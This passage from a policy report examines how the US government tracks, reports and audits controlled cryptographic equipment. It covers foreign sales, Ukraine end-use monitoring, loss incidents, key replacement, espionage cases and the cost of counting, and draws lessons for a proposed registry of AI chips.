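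Inaccurate destruction records may be the most worrying problem on the list. Once the central office accepts a destruction report, it closes the entry, and nobody looks for the item again. A false report can therefore hide a theft for much longer than six months. The same would be true of AI chips if an operator could remove them from a registry just by declaring them scrapped.

### Encryption equipment sold to foreign governments

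Counting equipment is harder when a foreign government holds it on its own territory. The United States has sold COMSEC equipment to foreign governments for years, mostly through Foreign Military Sales, in which the U.S. government is the seller. The current rules are in the Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Command, Control, Communications, Computer, Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance (C4ISR) and Communications Security* (2020).

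Most control comes before the sale. NATO members, Australia and New Zealand buy under standing agreements. For other countries, an American regional military command must first show that it needs to communicate securely with the country, or there must be a foreign policy reason for the sale. The buyer's wish to communicate with American forces is not enough. The Committee on National Security Systems then decides in two steps. A "release in principle" lets officials discuss particular products with the country, and a "release in specific" approves a defined quantity of named products. For a few common devices, such as certain key loaders, a country can get a general release with no quantity limit.

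NATO members, Australia and New Zealand own the equipment they buy. Other countries must sign a security agreement before they receive any equipment, and the United States keeps title to it. All buyers must return equipment bought through the program when they have finished with it, using the same program to send it to an NSA-approved facility that puts it out of use.

For each sale that includes CCIs, the seller and the buyer must also agree on a transportation plan. The plan describes the equipment and states where custody changes, how the equipment will travel, and which COMSEC accounts send and receive it. It must also cover any later return for repair. The shipper must notify the recipient in advance and be able to track the equipment throughout the journey. The outside of the package must not show the equipment's name or "CCI", which could attract attention. The recipient has 48 hours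 to sign and return the SF 153.

After delivery, all COMSEC products are subject to enhanced end-use monitoring, the stricter of two programs by which the Pentagon checks on equipment it has transferred. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency divides the work according to how much it trusts the buyer:

| Holder | Who monitors the equipment |
|---|---|
| NATO, its members, Australia and New Zealand | The holder, under its own COMSEC rules |
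| Other countries with a security agreement | American COMSEC custodians, funded through the sales program |
| Other countries without one | American military cooperation offices, which report to the regional command |

(The third group is a little puzzling, since the rules now require an agreement before delivery. It may consist of countries that received equipment earlier.)

An American custodian abroad can do what a custodian at home does, as long as the host government cooperates. That government has good reason to cooperate because it needs American keys to keep its equipment working with American forces, and it wants to buy more equipment. The buyer of an ordinary AI chip has less reason to cooperate. The buyer owns the chip outright and needs no key to use it, so the seller's main leverage is that it can refuse to sell more.

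### Overdue inventories in Ukraine

The best evidence on foreign counts concerns weapons, mainly in Ukraine. The United States uses enhanced monitoring for certain missiles, drones and night vision devices as well as for COMSEC equipment. It records the weapons results in a database called the Security Cooperation Information Portal and the COMSEC results in separate systems, so the overdue rates below leave out CCIs. An earlier evaluation by DoD OIG, the Pentagon's Office of Inspector General, lists secure communications equipment among the aid to Ukraine, but the weapons database cannot show whether anyone counted it on time.

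Weapons must normally be counted by serial number within 90 days of entering the database and again every 365 days. After the Russian invasion of February 2022, the American embassy in Kyiv closed, and DoD OIG found that the Pentagon had too few Americans in the country to monitor equipment as its own policy required. DoD OIG (2024) reported that by June 2, 2023, inventories were overdue for $1.005 billion of the $1.699 billion in closely monitored equipment, or 59 percent.

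An overdue count does not mean the item is missing. Federal Times' *Pentagon fell short in tracking 1 billion in Ukraine aid IG finds* (2024) reports that most of the poorly tracked items were night vision devices. The inspector general found no diversion but was not looking for any, so we can conclude little about whether it occurred.

DoD OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) reports that the overdue share fell from 60 percent in June 2023 to 12 percent in May 2024. The value of overdue items fell from $1 billion to $200 million, even though the total value of monitored equipment rose to $2.6 billion. The main reason was that the Ukrainian armed forces began to send quarterly inventories by serial number, which American staff compared with the database. The American services also got better at submitting serial numbers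 before shipment, and the transit bases in Poland improved their procedures.

Part of the improvement came from American staff making a missile's entry inactive when Ukraine reported it as fired, lost or destroyed, so that it no longer counted as overdue. Two-thirds of the items still overdue in April 2024 had entered Ukraine in 2022, and nobody had ever counted 91 percent of those. Many were Javelin and Stinger missiles that Ukrainian troops had probably fired.

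The reports were sometimes late or wrong. Of the losses (items fired, lost or destroyed) that Ukraine reported in its inventory for the first quarter of 2024, 49 percent had occurred between February 2022 and October 2023. The Americans therefore learned of some losses up to about two years late, although an annual count should reveal a loss within 12 months. The staff also identified 421 items that Ukraine had listed as lost, destroyed or fired but later found on hand. The database lacked some serial numbers that appeared in Ukrainian inventories.

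Ukraine is an extreme case because it was fighting a war and used up much of the equipment. Chips in a data center in a peaceful country would be far easier to count. Even in wartime, the rate improved quickly once Ukraine reported regularly and someone checked its reports against an independent list of serial numbers. A chip registry could use the same method, although a buyer who intends to divert chips will not report as honestly as an ally that wants more weapons.

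The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, found that the Pentagon lacked good data on whether equipment had reached Ukraine, and that the Pentagon had changed its monitoring there without assessing the effect.

The weakest records were for equipment that reached Ukraine from other countries. A country that has bought American weapons needs the State Department's consent to give them to someone else. DoD OIG found that 30 percent of the closely monitored items that arrived this way had no inventory data in the database. The State Department approved the transfers but had no agreement with the Pentagon to notify the offices that kept the records. According to GAO, Pentagon officials often did not learn of an approved transfer until the equipment entered Ukraine, if they learned of it at all, and neither department verified delivery.

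These transfers were legal, and the governments involved were friendly and had little reason to hide them. An AI chip can also be resold several times. If the agency that approves resales does not inform the one that keeps the registry, the registry will soon list chips under companies that no longer have them.

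## How losses are reported and what the record shows

If a custodian cannot find an item and no paperwork explains where it went, the unit must report the loss to several outside offices, usually within three days. NSA set up the National COMSEC Incident Reporting System to collect such reports. Key managers use the reports to decide when to replace keys, and NSA searches them for trends across the government. The reports could also show how often equipment goes missing, but the government keeps most of them secret. The public record consists mainly of audits of military property in general and a few well-known captures and spy cases.

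### Kinds of incident

The U.S. Navy divides COMSEC incidents into three categories:

- Physical incidents include loss, theft, tampering and access by people without the right clearance.
- Cryptographic incidents are errors or faults in encryption, such as using a key after it has expired or sending a message in the clear because a device has failed.
- Personnel incidents concern people with access, such as a radio operator who defects or a custodian who deliberately falsifies records.

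Many physical incidents involve no missing equipment. For example, a unit must report a package that arrives with a damaged inner wrapper, a repair by an unqualified technician, and the deliberate destruction of equipment in an emergency.

The Navy also treats an item as lost if the unit cannot produce a required record of its transfer or destruction. Without the signed record, the unit must report a loss even if everyone remembers destroying the item. This puts the burden of proof on the holder. A chip registry could apply the same rule to an operator who claims to have scrapped a chip but has no record of doing so.

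Units deal with smaller lapses, the "practices dangerous to security", mostly on their own. If a sailor loses an unclassified device that is not a CCI, the unit writes a memorandum for its commander and asks the Navy's COMSEC authority for a replacement, but NSA does not receive a report. The CCI marking therefore turns the loss of an unclassified device into a national matter. (CHVPs, the less strictly controlled category, also have lighter reporting duties.)

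The U.S. Army makes a similar distinction for mismatched records. Under its *Safeguarding and Controlling Communications Security Material* (2012), a unit that cannot explain why a CCI's serial number differs from the one on the books has five working days to tell its own chain of command. If there is any sign of fraud or device substitution, the unit must file a full incident report.

### Deadlines and recipients

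The U.S. Navy sets the deadline by how quickly an adversary could make use of what is missing:

| Time allowed after discovery | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 hours | Incidents with key that is in use or takes effect within 15 days; theft, tampering, espionage, defection, sabotage or unauthorized copying; incidents with nuclear command and control material |
| 48 hours | Incidents with key that takes effect later, key that has already been replaced, or reserve key |
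| 72 hours | Everything else |

A missing radio with no cryptographic key loaded falls in the last group if there is no sign of theft. If someone has cut the storeroom lock, the loss becomes a suspected theft, and the unit has 24 hours to report it.

A loss can go unnoticed for months between counts. These deadlines add little to that delay, so counting more often would help much more than shortening the deadlines.

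A unit must report a loss without waiting for its own inquiry or a criminal investigation. If a report through normal channels might alert a suspect, the unit must inform NSA or the Navy's COMSEC authority by another secure route. The Army wants the first report on time, even if it is incomplete, and updates every 30 days until the final report.

The report goes to many offices at once. If a ship in the Pacific loses a radio that contains a key, it must notify the key's controlling authority, which manages the key and decides who uses it. It must also notify NSA, the Navy's COMSEC authority, the fleet, the ship's superiors and the regional audit team. If the missing material is classified, the Naval Criminal Investigative Service also receives a copy. With this many recipients, a friendly superior would find it hard to suppress the report, although nothing prevents the ship from failing to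 send it.

The unit that discovers an incident reports it, even if another unit caused it. Recipients, for example, file most of the reports about material sent by an unapproved method, so a sender cannot count on a mistake going unreported.

### What a report contains

A Navy report has eleven numbered paragraphs. The first few identify the account, the material and the people involved. The reporting unit lists equipment with accounting legend code 1 by serial number and other equipment by quantity. It identifies people by job and clearance, and gives their names only in personnel incidents. The unit then describes what happened in chronological order and states what it has done to limit the damage, whether an investigation has started, and when the account was last audited.

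The contents of one paragraph in the incident report depend on the type of incident. For a loss, the unit describes when someone last saw the item, what the unit has done to find it, and how likely it is that someone took it. The unit must also explain how it disposes of waste, since material may have gone out with the trash. After an aircraft crash, the unit says whether the wreckage is in hostile territory and how soon anyone secured the site. If material went overboard, the unit estimates the depth of the water, says whether foreign ships were nearby, and judges whether an unfriendly country could salvage the material.

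A U.S. Navy sample report from an imaginary ship, the USS Shellback, shows how low the threshold for reporting is. Two sailors were on watch over a safe holding a key classified Secret. They closed the safe without spinning the dial, one of them left, and the other was alone with the unlocked safe for about ten minutes. The room had a coded lock and a visitors' log, and a full inventory found nothing missing. The ship still sent a report, classified Confidential, to the key's controlling authority, NSA and several other offices. In a sample closing message, the reviewers agree that there was no compromise and tell the ship to prevent a recurrence.

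### Grading the likelihood of access

Someone must then decide whether an unauthorized person probably gained access. For incidents involving cryptographic key, the controlling authority normally decides, and it has ten working days to send its assessment. NSA evaluates incidents with signs of tampering and most incidents involving equipment held by foreign users.

The U.S. Army uses three grades:

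- "Compromise" means that the material is irretrievably lost, or that the evidence clearly proves an unauthorized person could get at it.
- "Compromise cannot be ruled out" means that an unauthorized person could have had it, but no clear evidence shows that anyone did.
- "No compromise" means that the evidence clearly points the other way.

The Navy's manual defines only two findings, compromise and no compromise, and evaluators choose whichever is more likely on the evidence. According to the manual, even experienced evaluators with all the facts often have to make a subjective judgment, so it gives default answers for common cases. Lost key counts as compromised, even if it turns up again, unless the unit can be sure that it was secure the whole time. If a visitor without clearance had an escort, the default is no compromise. The default is the same if a sailor with access to key goes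 absent without leave, provided that a count of everything the sailor could have reached finds nothing missing and there is no sign of defection.

The services' figures are hard to compare because they use different scales. Suppose someone leaves an encrypted radio in an unlocked truck overnight, and it is still there in the morning. An Army evaluator can choose the middle grade, but a Navy evaluator has to decide whether the radio was compromised. If one service reported more compromises than the other, the difference might come only from the grades available.

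### Losses with and without a key

When an Army CCI goes missing without a key in it, the property book officer normally reports the loss, because the device is on the property book. If the device held a key, the COMSEC custodian reports the loss through COMSEC channels and must identify both the device and the key. The controlling authority's immediate task is then to replace the key.

The authorities can do less about the loss of an unkeyed device. They can search for it, warn investigators and consider whether an adversary could learn the design from it. The Army still requires a formal investigation whenever a CCI is physically lost, with or without a key, and a Navy unit must report the loss as a COMSEC incident. The Navy does not count the loss of an unkeyed GPS receiver as a COMSEC incident, but the unit must still report it by secure email to the command that manages satellite communications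 security.

The government does not usually abandon a design when a device is lost. Some modern equipment runs its encryption algorithm as software, and the U.S. Army does not automatically replace the algorithm even when an adversary may have captured a unit with everything needed to decrypt that software. The Army reasons that the hardware's other protections would make the software difficult for an unsophisticated adversary to reach. A major intelligence service, however, may have the time and laboratories to defeat those protections.

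### Replacing the key

Replacing the key before it expires, which practitioners call supersession, contains most of the damage from a loss. The captured device still works, but it can no longer read what everyone else sends.

Suppose the members of a radio network share a key that takes effect at time *s*. Someone steals a radio, the custodian reports it, and the network switches to a new key at time *r*. A thief who can use or extract the old key, and who has recorded the network's traffic, can read everything sent from *s* to *r*, including messages from before the theft.

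For example, a key takes effect at the start of Monday and would normally last a week. A thief takes a radio on Wednesday, the custodian reports it on Thursday, and the network changes keys at midnight that night. The thief can read four days of traffic instead of seven. If the radio also contained the keys for the next three weeks, replacing all of them reduces the exposure from 28 days to four. The exposure depends heavily on how soon the custodian notices the theft, because the network has no reason to change keys early until then.

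A shared key is hard to replace because every radio in the network needs the new one. Newer systems give each device its own key. When one of these keys is compromised, its managers send NSA the identification number by the fastest secure means, and NSA blocks only that key, as it could with the STU-III.

A new key cannot protect messages already sent with the old one. After the controlling authority warns the members of the network, the U.S. Army expects each affected commander to judge what an enemy could have learned and, if necessary, to review every message sent with the old key. If those messages revealed next week's route, for example, the commander can change it.

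The Navy's wartime rules show how much protection comes from short key lifetimes. A unit deployed in combat does not have to file an incident report for a lost key if the network will replace the key within 48 hours and nobody suspects espionage. The Army waives the formal report in similar circumstances but still requires an immediate warning to the controlling authority and a brief account.

### Items found without a record

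After reporting a loss, a Navy custodian must also file a relief from accountability report that refers to the incident report. Otherwise, the central office continues to list the item as in stock. In the Army, this relief covers only the COMSEC records, and the unit must settle separately who is responsible for the property.

A Navy custodian normally returns a found device to the books by filing a possession report. If the records show that the unit destroyed the device, the Navy requires an incident report instead, because two people signed for a destruction that did not happen. Army rules require anyone who comes across an unattended item to take custody of it. The commander who then has it must report and investigate the find, even if nobody can readily establish whose item it is.

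These finds can expose false destruction reports that inventories would miss. Likewise, if an inspector found a working AI chip that a registry listed as scrapped, the operator's other scrapping reports would be worth rechecking.

### Penalties and the incentive to report

According to the Army's regulation, the most damaging failure is one that nobody can correct because nobody reported it. Punishing people for losses may lead to more unreported failures. The Navy therefore advises against disciplining anyone for reporting an incident, unless the incident resulted from their willful or gross neglect.

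Reporting a loss is riskier in the Army. Besides the mandatory investigation, a missing CCI can lead to a separate inquiry into who should pay for it. Commanders must send unfavorable information about anyone at fault to the authorities who decide on security clearances, so people who honestly report a loss could damage their own careers. Concealing a loss is also risky, because commanders must consider disciplining anyone who knowingly fails to report or falsifies records. Commanders are personally accountable for late reports.

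A custodian who considers only self-interest will conceal a loss if the harm they would suffer from being caught, multiplied by the chance of being caught, is less than the harm they would suffer from reporting it. If being caught would be five times as harmful as reporting, they will conceal the loss whenever the chance of being caught is below 20 percent. Authorities can encourage reporting by making it less harmful to the custodian, making the consequences of concealment more severe, or making discovery more likely.

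Serial numbers and outside audits make a loss more likely to be discovered, and the Navy's leniency reduces the penalty for reporting one. A chip registry would have more trouble getting companies to report losses if a company that reported missing chips could lose permission to buy more. The penalty for reporting, *R*, might then be much larger than any fine for keeping quiet.

### Audits of missing equipment

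The most direct public evidence about CCIs is the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Handling, Controlling, and Accounting of Controlled Cryptographic Items* (2024). It covered the seven of the federal government's 22 central offices of record that are in the Department of Defense. The inspectors reviewed the policies of all seven and interviewed their staff. In February and March 2024, they also visited bases in South Korea and Hawaii to examine how organizations under three of the offices stored and shipped CCIs.

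The inspectors concluded that all seven offices complied with federal and departmental instructions, and made no recommendations. This is good evidence that the offices have the required rules and oversight, but weaker evidence that all the equipment is there, since an office can follow every instruction and still have radios go missing from its accounts. The inspectors requested data on CCI inventories and incidents, but the public summary contains no figures on losses, and the department has withheld even a redacted version of the full report.

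Older audits are less favorable, although most examine military property in general. The Army keeps most CCIs on ordinary property books, so weaknesses in that system could affect CCIs too.

During the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, units handed in equipment at special yards for shipment home or reissue. *The Army Needs to Improve the Processes for Reporting Inventory Losses* (2014), by the DoD Office of Inspector General, examined how well those yards reported losses. The brigade in charge was late in reporting 156,000 missing pieces worth up to $419.5 million, according to the Daily Herald's *Army slow to track down U.S. war gear missing in Afghanistan* (2014). The inspectors noted that the Army had to track thousands of sensitive items, such as encryption devices, radios and weapons, but they did not say how many of the missing pieces were encryption devices. The total number of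 missing pieces is also uncertain, because the Washington Free Beacon's *$420M in U.S. Weapons, 'Sensitive Items' Go Missing in Afghanistan* gives it as 15,600.

The record shows reporting delays more clearly than the number of losses. The Army allowed 75 days to report a property loss, but the reports the inspectors reviewed took an average of 318 days from the date someone determined that the item was missing. The inspectors attributed this partly to a lack of urgency. A COMSEC report is due in 72 hours, so a unit that followed both sets of rules would have reported a missing CCI to the COMSEC authorities long before it finished the property paperwork. It is doubtful that units that filed their property reports eight months late met the 72-hour deadline.

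The problem continued in 2014. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Contract Oversight for Redistribution Property Assistance Team Operations in Afghanistan Needs Improvement* (2015) found at least $26.5 million in property unaccounted for that year, including sensitive items, and one loss that had gone unreported for almost 11 months. By then the brigade's commander had tightened the contractor's instructions and stressed prompt reporting. American commanders were also concerned about CCIs. The Black Vault's *Retrograde of Sensitive Equipment and Materiel, Afghanistan* (2014), a page in an online archive of government records, describes a separate Army audit of how units and yards accounted for, secured and disposed of CCIs during the withdrawal.

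Shipments within the United States have had similar problems. For fiscal year 1998, the Army reported losing $297,000 worth of inventory in shipment. GAO's *Defense Inventory* reviewed the logistics and accounting records and found that the Army could not account for about $900 million worth, roughly 3,000 times as much. The missing items included classified and sensitive ones, such as night vision equipment and parts of guided missiles. Many of the shipments GAO examined had arrived, but no one had properly documented the receipt. The true loss was therefore probably well below $900 million, but the Army's reported figure was not a reliable estimate of it.

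In another report, on equipment that the Army sent to contractors for repair, GAO estimated that nobody could confirm the arrival of about 15 percent of the unclassified shipments, worth roughly $68 million. GAO did not single out encryption equipment in either report. However, an Army CCI that needs repair travels through supply channels as an unclassified item, and the signed receipt should confirm that it arrived.

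Equipment can also leave the system through surplus sales. According to a GAO summary reproduced in OODA Loop's *Control Breakdowns Present Significant Security Risk and Continuing Waste and In* (2006), weak controls over sensitive surplus equipment had led to losses and thefts, and members of the public had bought some of the items. The summary does not mention encryption devices. The Army forbids units to hand CCIs to the military surplus office and sends the devices to Tobyhanna for disposal. A unit that hands one over by mistake but recovers it before the office disposes of it reports only to its own superiors. If the office has already disposed of the device, the unit must file a full incident report.

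The Navy's rules also cover unauthorized offers or sales of government-owned COMSEC material. The Navy's COMSEC authority gathers the facts, and NSA makes the final evaluation. This procedure suggests that such sales happen, or at least that officials expect them, but it doesn't show how often they occur.

### Captures and betrayals

The best-known losses came from enemy action or espionage rather than careless custodians. In four of the five main cases, an adversary took equipment by force or after a military collapse, and the United States knew almost immediately. In the fifth, the Walker spy ring, no device went missing, and the Navy remained unaware for more than 17 years.

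North Korea seized the USS Pueblo, an American intelligence ship, on January 23, 1968. The crew tried to smash the machines and burn the papers, but much of the material survived, including encryption machines and technical manuals. The loss resulted from an armed attack rather than an accounting failure, and nobody needed an inventory to discover it because the ship was in radio contact with its base during the attack. Records of what was on board could still help the Navy decide which keys to replace.

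The Navy could expect new keys to limit the damage from the Pueblo's capture. But John Walker, a Navy communications specialist, had begun selling keys to the Soviet Union around the end of 1967. If North Korea shared the captured machines with the Soviets, as seems likely, the Soviets had the machines and kept getting new keys from Walker, so replacing the keys could not shut them out.

Walker left the Navy in 1976 but kept spying through accomplices, chiefly Jerry Whitworth, another Navy communications specialist. They mostly photographed key lists and returned the originals, so the Navy could still count each list and sign for its destruction on schedule. The FBI arrested Walker in 1985 after his former wife reported him.

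Accounting could not detect Walker's offense. He had served as a custodian, so the Navy had trusted him to protect the material he was copying. Sealed packaging is a better defense against this kind of theft than counting, because a spy must open the package to photograph its contents. Navy units must now report any unexplained removal of a key from its packaging. The U.S. Army requires people with continuing access to classified key to report foreign travel and agree to possible polygraph testing. It exempts people who handle only unkeyed CCIs, so it appears to consider insiders a greater danger to keys than to devices.

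When South Vietnam fell in April 1975, North Vietnamese forces captured large stocks of American-supplied equipment, including encryption devices. As with the Pueblo, the loss was obvious, and no custodian could have prevented it. NSA could have used a complete inventory to identify the captured models, but not to recover them.

On April 1, 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter and made an emergency landing on the island of Hainan. The crew of 24 had little time to destroy the equipment and keys on board and did not finish. China held them for 11 days and returned the aircraft in pieces that July. Again, the United States knew of the loss at once. It could replace the keys, but China had months to study whatever hardware had survived.

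The last case is the collapse of the Afghan government in August 2021. About $7 billion worth of equipment that the United States had given to Afghan forces was still in the country, including most of their radios and the associated encryption devices. Some of the radios were commercial models, so some of the encryption devices may never have been CCIs. The Afghan forces had owned the equipment, and once they dissolved, there was no custodian who could provide a count.

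NSA introduced the CCI category in the mid-1980s, after the Pueblo and South Vietnam cases and almost all of Walker's spying. Those cases involved older equipment under older rules, and the machines on the Pueblo were classified. Only the EP-3 and Afghanistan cases date from the current system's period, and they provide little evidence about routine accounting because inventories, however frequent, cannot prevent a capture.

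Preparation for an emergency matters more in such cases. The Army requires every COMSEC account to have an emergency plan, which should normally call for destroying keys rather than evacuating them. It also advises units to keep less material. If a foreign government seized a data center full of AI chips, a registry could do little more than list the seized chips.

### Why there is no loss rate

Calculating the share of CCIs lost each year requires both the number lost and the number in service. The government rarely publishes the number in service, and most incident reports are kept from the public. The U.S. Navy classifies nearly all its incident messages as Confidential or higher, and the Army exempts even its unclassified reports from automatic release.

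Each year the U.S. Army office that audits COMSEC accounts must report to headquarters the number of accounts, how many of those it audited failed, how many incidents units reported, and how many of these may have led to a compromise. It must also compare the results with the previous two years, so officials who read the assessments can see whether incidents are becoming more common. Outsiders can see the reporting requirement but not the figures.

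Even a published count of reported losses would be hard to interpret. If *N* devices are in service, a fraction *p* disappears each year, and units discover and report a fraction *d* of those losses, the number of reports each year is *N* × *p* × *d*. Suppose a service files 30 reports in a year. If it has 100,000 devices and reports every loss, its loss rate is 0.03 percent. If it has 20,000 devices and reports only half its losses, the rate is 0.3 percent. An increase in reports could mean that more equipment is disappearing or that custodians are reporting losses more honestly.

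The absence of public scandals about missing CCIs could therefore mean that the accounting is very good, or that losses are frequent but units never notice them or the records remain classified. A chip registry that published its total stock, the number of chips missing and the results of independent spot checks would soon provide better public evidence on item-by-item accounting than decades of experience with CCIs have.

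## What the accounting costs and how its rules were lightened

The government publishes little about how many CCIs go missing, but there is some evidence of how much work it takes to track them. The holder's staff do this work, which is mostly paperwork, briefings and inspections as well as counting. NSA has lightened the rules at least twice, first with the CCI category and later with cryptographic high value products (CHVPs).

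### What a holder has to do

In 1997, a small company with a defense contract that wanted a few STU-III secure telephones had to nominate a custodian and an alternate, both with security clearances, according to the Department of Defense Security Institute. It also needed a "command authority", who registered the company's name for display on other people's telephones, and a "user representative", who ordered the keys. In a small company, the custodian could also fill both of these roles.

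A government representative briefed the custodian and the alternate. If the account was to hold any equipment besides STU-III telephones, they also had to take NSA's course for custodians. The company wrote its own security procedures, and every user had to read them and sign a statement. It could install the telephones only in private offices or in work areas where it controlled access, and nobody could move one without the custodian's approval.

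The custodian kept an index card for every accountable item and kept each card for three years after the item left. If the company sent a telephone away for repair, it normally erased the key first and never packed an ignition key in the same box. Even changing the company's name meant more paperwork, because it invalidated the control agreement with NSA.

Military units have further duties. U.S. Navy account managers do self-assessments twice a year, and the Navy's *COMSEC Management for Commanding Officers Handbook* contains checklists they can also use for monthly spot checks.

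Some of the burden is hard to measure in hours. Dillon, Fox and colleagues (1992) argued in *The Communications Security Material System*, after the Gulf War, that the Navy and Marine Corps system had to become "more usable, flexible, and effective". All four were captains, three in the Marine Corps and one in the Army, so they wrote as users of the system.

NSA knew of such complaints much earlier. In *A History of U.S. Communications Security*, a set of lectures for newcomers to the field, Boak (1981) conceded that a commander could reasonably ask whether an assault platoon should carry an encryption device or more ammunition. Encryption equipment takes money, space and people, and it can make communications slower or less reliable. Boak thought its value could rarely be quantified, because so many other things affect whether a mission succeeds. During the Vietnam War, losses of reconnaissance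 drones fell from as many as two or three a week to one or two a year after the Americans secured the radio links, but he would not give encryption all the credit, since the drones had also become more maneuverable.

Boak was writing about encryption in general, but accounting has the same difficulty. A custodian can add up the hours spent on inventories but cannot easily say how many thefts those inventories deterred.

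### What two Navy facilities spent on counting

*The Implementation of Unique Item Identification for the Navy's Communications Security Equipment* (Calimlim, Cooney and Phan, 2010) gives a measured cost for the count itself. Calimlim, Cooney and Phan, Navy civilians studying at the Naval Postgraduate School, interviewed supervisors at the Navy's two encryption repair facilities.

| | San Diego | Norfolk |
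|---|---|---|
| Items | 9,837 | 7,860 |
| COMSEC accounts | 1 | 2 |
| Staff time for each count | 2 people for 80 hours | 2 people for 160 hours |
| Reported labor rate, with overhead | $115 an hour | $42 an hour |
| Reported cost of two counts a year | $36,800 | $26,880 |

San Diego therefore needed about one minute of staff time per item and Norfolk about two and a half. Norfolk took longer because its staff had to travel to 17 groups of users around Hampton Roads and find times when those users were available.

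The reported San Diego cost may be twice the actual cost. Calimlim and colleagues write that the labor rate there was 37 percent higher than in Norfolk, but $115 is 174 percent higher than Norfolk's $42. Half of $115, or $57.50, is 37 percent higher. Most likely, $115 was the combined rate for both technicians, and the calculation then doubled it. If so, San Diego spent $18,400 a year, or a little under $2 per item, compared with about $3.40 in Norfolk.

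These figures are low, but they assume that every item is present and that the records match. In a separate model of the inventory process, Calimlim and colleagues allowed two people 16 hours to count the equipment and another 16 hours to resolve discrepancies, plus 8 hours for the central office to work on the same discrepancies. On those assumptions, correcting the records takes more work than counting the equipment.

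The Navy also counts its equipment twice a year, which is more often than it has to. Calimlim and colleagues describe the national requirement as two inventories a year for keys but only one for equipment. Following that minimum would have halved the cost of counting equipment but doubled the average delay before the Navy noticed a loss, from three months to six.

The project's main question was whether the Navy should put a machine-readable label on each item and count with hand-held scanners. According to the model, scanners would reduce the annual cost of the process from $2,708 to $286, or by 89 percent. However, the formula weights the cost of each task by how long the task takes to learn, so these figures are not actual staff costs. The hours in the model fall by only 55 percent, from 148 to 66 a year. Even the smaller saving is an assumption, because nobody had timed a count with the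 scanners.

Labels for the Navy's COMSEC equipment, about 440,000 items, came to $9.7 million at $22 each, the cheapest of five quotes. That did not include the cost of sending teams to find and label the equipment, or of changing the software. If scanners saved half of a counting cost of $2 to $3.40 per item, the Navy would need 13 to 22 years to recover the price of each label. Savings on discrepancies could shorten this considerably, but Calimlim and colleagues also doubted that the Navy would recover its investment soon enough. A chip registry could avoid much of this expense by using serial numbers that manufacturers assign in the factory.

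NSA had a different objection to the project. Labeled items would go into a central Pentagon registry, and NSA worried that so much COMSEC data in one place might have to be classified at a higher level than the individual entries. A complete list of AI chips and their locations would raise a similar problem, since a foreign government or a thief could use it to find the largest clusters.

### An estimate for one small account

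Repair facilities with thousands of items are unusual holders, so the following estimate is for a contractor with five STU-III telephones, ten users, a custodian and an alternate. The Department of Defense Security Institute set out the duties in 1997, but the hours are assumptions.

| Duty | Assumption | Staff hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Compare keys received with NSA's monthly notices | 30 minutes a month | 6 |
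| Count telephones and keys every six months | Two people for 90 minutes each time | 6 |
| Brief users and issue ignition keys | 30 minutes per user, with the custodian present | 10 |
| Call NSA to renew the keys | 12 minutes per telephone | 1 |
| Prepare receipts, reports and record cards | Six transactions of one hour | 6 |
| Prepare for and attend inspections | One and a half days | 12 |
| Maintain written procedures and files | One day | 8 |
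| Investigate a discrepancy | One a year, taking a day | 8 |
| **Total** | | **57** |

Setting up the account might take another 33 hours for letters, procedures, briefings and installation. If the custodian and the alternate both took a week-long course, that would add 80 hours.

At $42 to $57.50 an hour, the rates the Navy facilities probably paid, 57 hours a year would cost about $2,400 to $3,300. That is roughly $480 to $660 a year per telephone, for a device that NSA hoped would sell for $2,000. The comparison exaggerates the burden somewhat, because the labor rates date from 2010 and the price target from 1984. An AI chip costs far more than a telephone, so the cost of the same hours would be a much smaller share of its price.

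The total could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but the breakdown matters more. Counting takes only 6 of the 57 hours, so the Navy figures probably leave out most of the work of keeping a small account. The roughly 26 hours spent on monthly checks, inspections and files would hardly change if the company bought more telephones. With 50 telephones and 100 users, the estimate rises to 336 hours, but the time per telephone falls from 11.4 hours to 6.7. Rules of this kind therefore require the most time per device from companies that hold only a few.

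The government eased the rules for companies that held only STU-III equipment. They could open a special type of account, for which the custodians' course was optional. Industrial security inspectors audited these accounts during their regular visits, so the companies did not have to host a separate NSA audit team.

### From classified machines to CCIs

Only people with clearances may handle classified encryption machines, and the holder must store the machines as classified material even when they contain no key. This is practical in a guarded communications center but would have been very awkward in thousands of ordinary offices.

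By the mid-1980s, the government wanted encryption in those offices. The Department of Defense Security Institute describes a 1986 instruction that required defense contractors to use NSA-approved encryption whenever they transmitted classified or sensitive unclassified information. NSA designed the STU-III for widespread use, which would have been impractical if the telephone had remained classified overnight.

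The CCI category dates from the same period and removed this obstacle, because a telephone without its ignition key was unclassified. By March 1988, the Department of Defense's supplement for contractors had a full set of CCI rules. It set separate requirements for classified and unclassified COMSEC accounts, and its provisions for manufacturers included a paragraph on the "Transition from Classified to CCI".

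NSA also changed how it obtained equipment. One program let a manufacturer with an NSA contract build more units than the government had ordered and sell them directly to eligible buyers, typically government organizations and contractors. Another let companies develop their own products with built-in encryption. These companies had to be free of foreign ownership, control or influence and obtain security clearances for their facilities, and NSA had to evaluate each product before the company could sell it.

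The U.S. Air Force's *Operational Instruction for the Secure Telephone Unit (STU-III) Type 1* (1998) is the clearest evidence that NSA and the services wanted the STU-III to be widely used. It directed units to replace or supplement their telephones with STU-IIIs where appropriate, and forbade them to add stricter controls that would discourage general use. Officials could have a STU-III at home or in a car. Foreign cleaners and maintenance workers could be alone in a room with an unkeyed STU-III if the commander judged the risk of tampering acceptable.

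The Air Force took some precautions in return. Where foreign nationals had access to a telephone, an American had to check every month that it was still there. Units could not normally move a telephone to a place where tampering would be a greater concern, and if they had to, qualified technicians examined it first.

The CCI category made it much easier to own and use encryption equipment, but it did not reduce the accounting much. The U.S. Air Force still reported every STU-III to a central office by serial number, and contractors still counted theirs twice a year.

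### Cryptographic high value products

In February 2012, the Committee on National Security Systems went further with its instruction on CHVPs. It gave two connected reasons. Federal agencies needed to share information with other American bodies and foreign governments, and NSA could now approve products that relied on public encryption standards.

A CHVP may protect information classified up to Secret. For Top Secret information, agencies normally need classified equipment or a CCI. The committee named the IPS-250 and the RF-310M-HH as examples of CHVPs.

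The accounting for CHVPs is lighter than for CCIs. An agency may track CHVPs in its ordinary property system, alongside its computers, but it must keep a complete record of every transaction for auditors. It may ship them like other expensive equipment if the packaging would show tampering. It can also decide how to destroy unkeyed units, whereas a Navy custodian must wait for disposition instructions before destroying a CCI.

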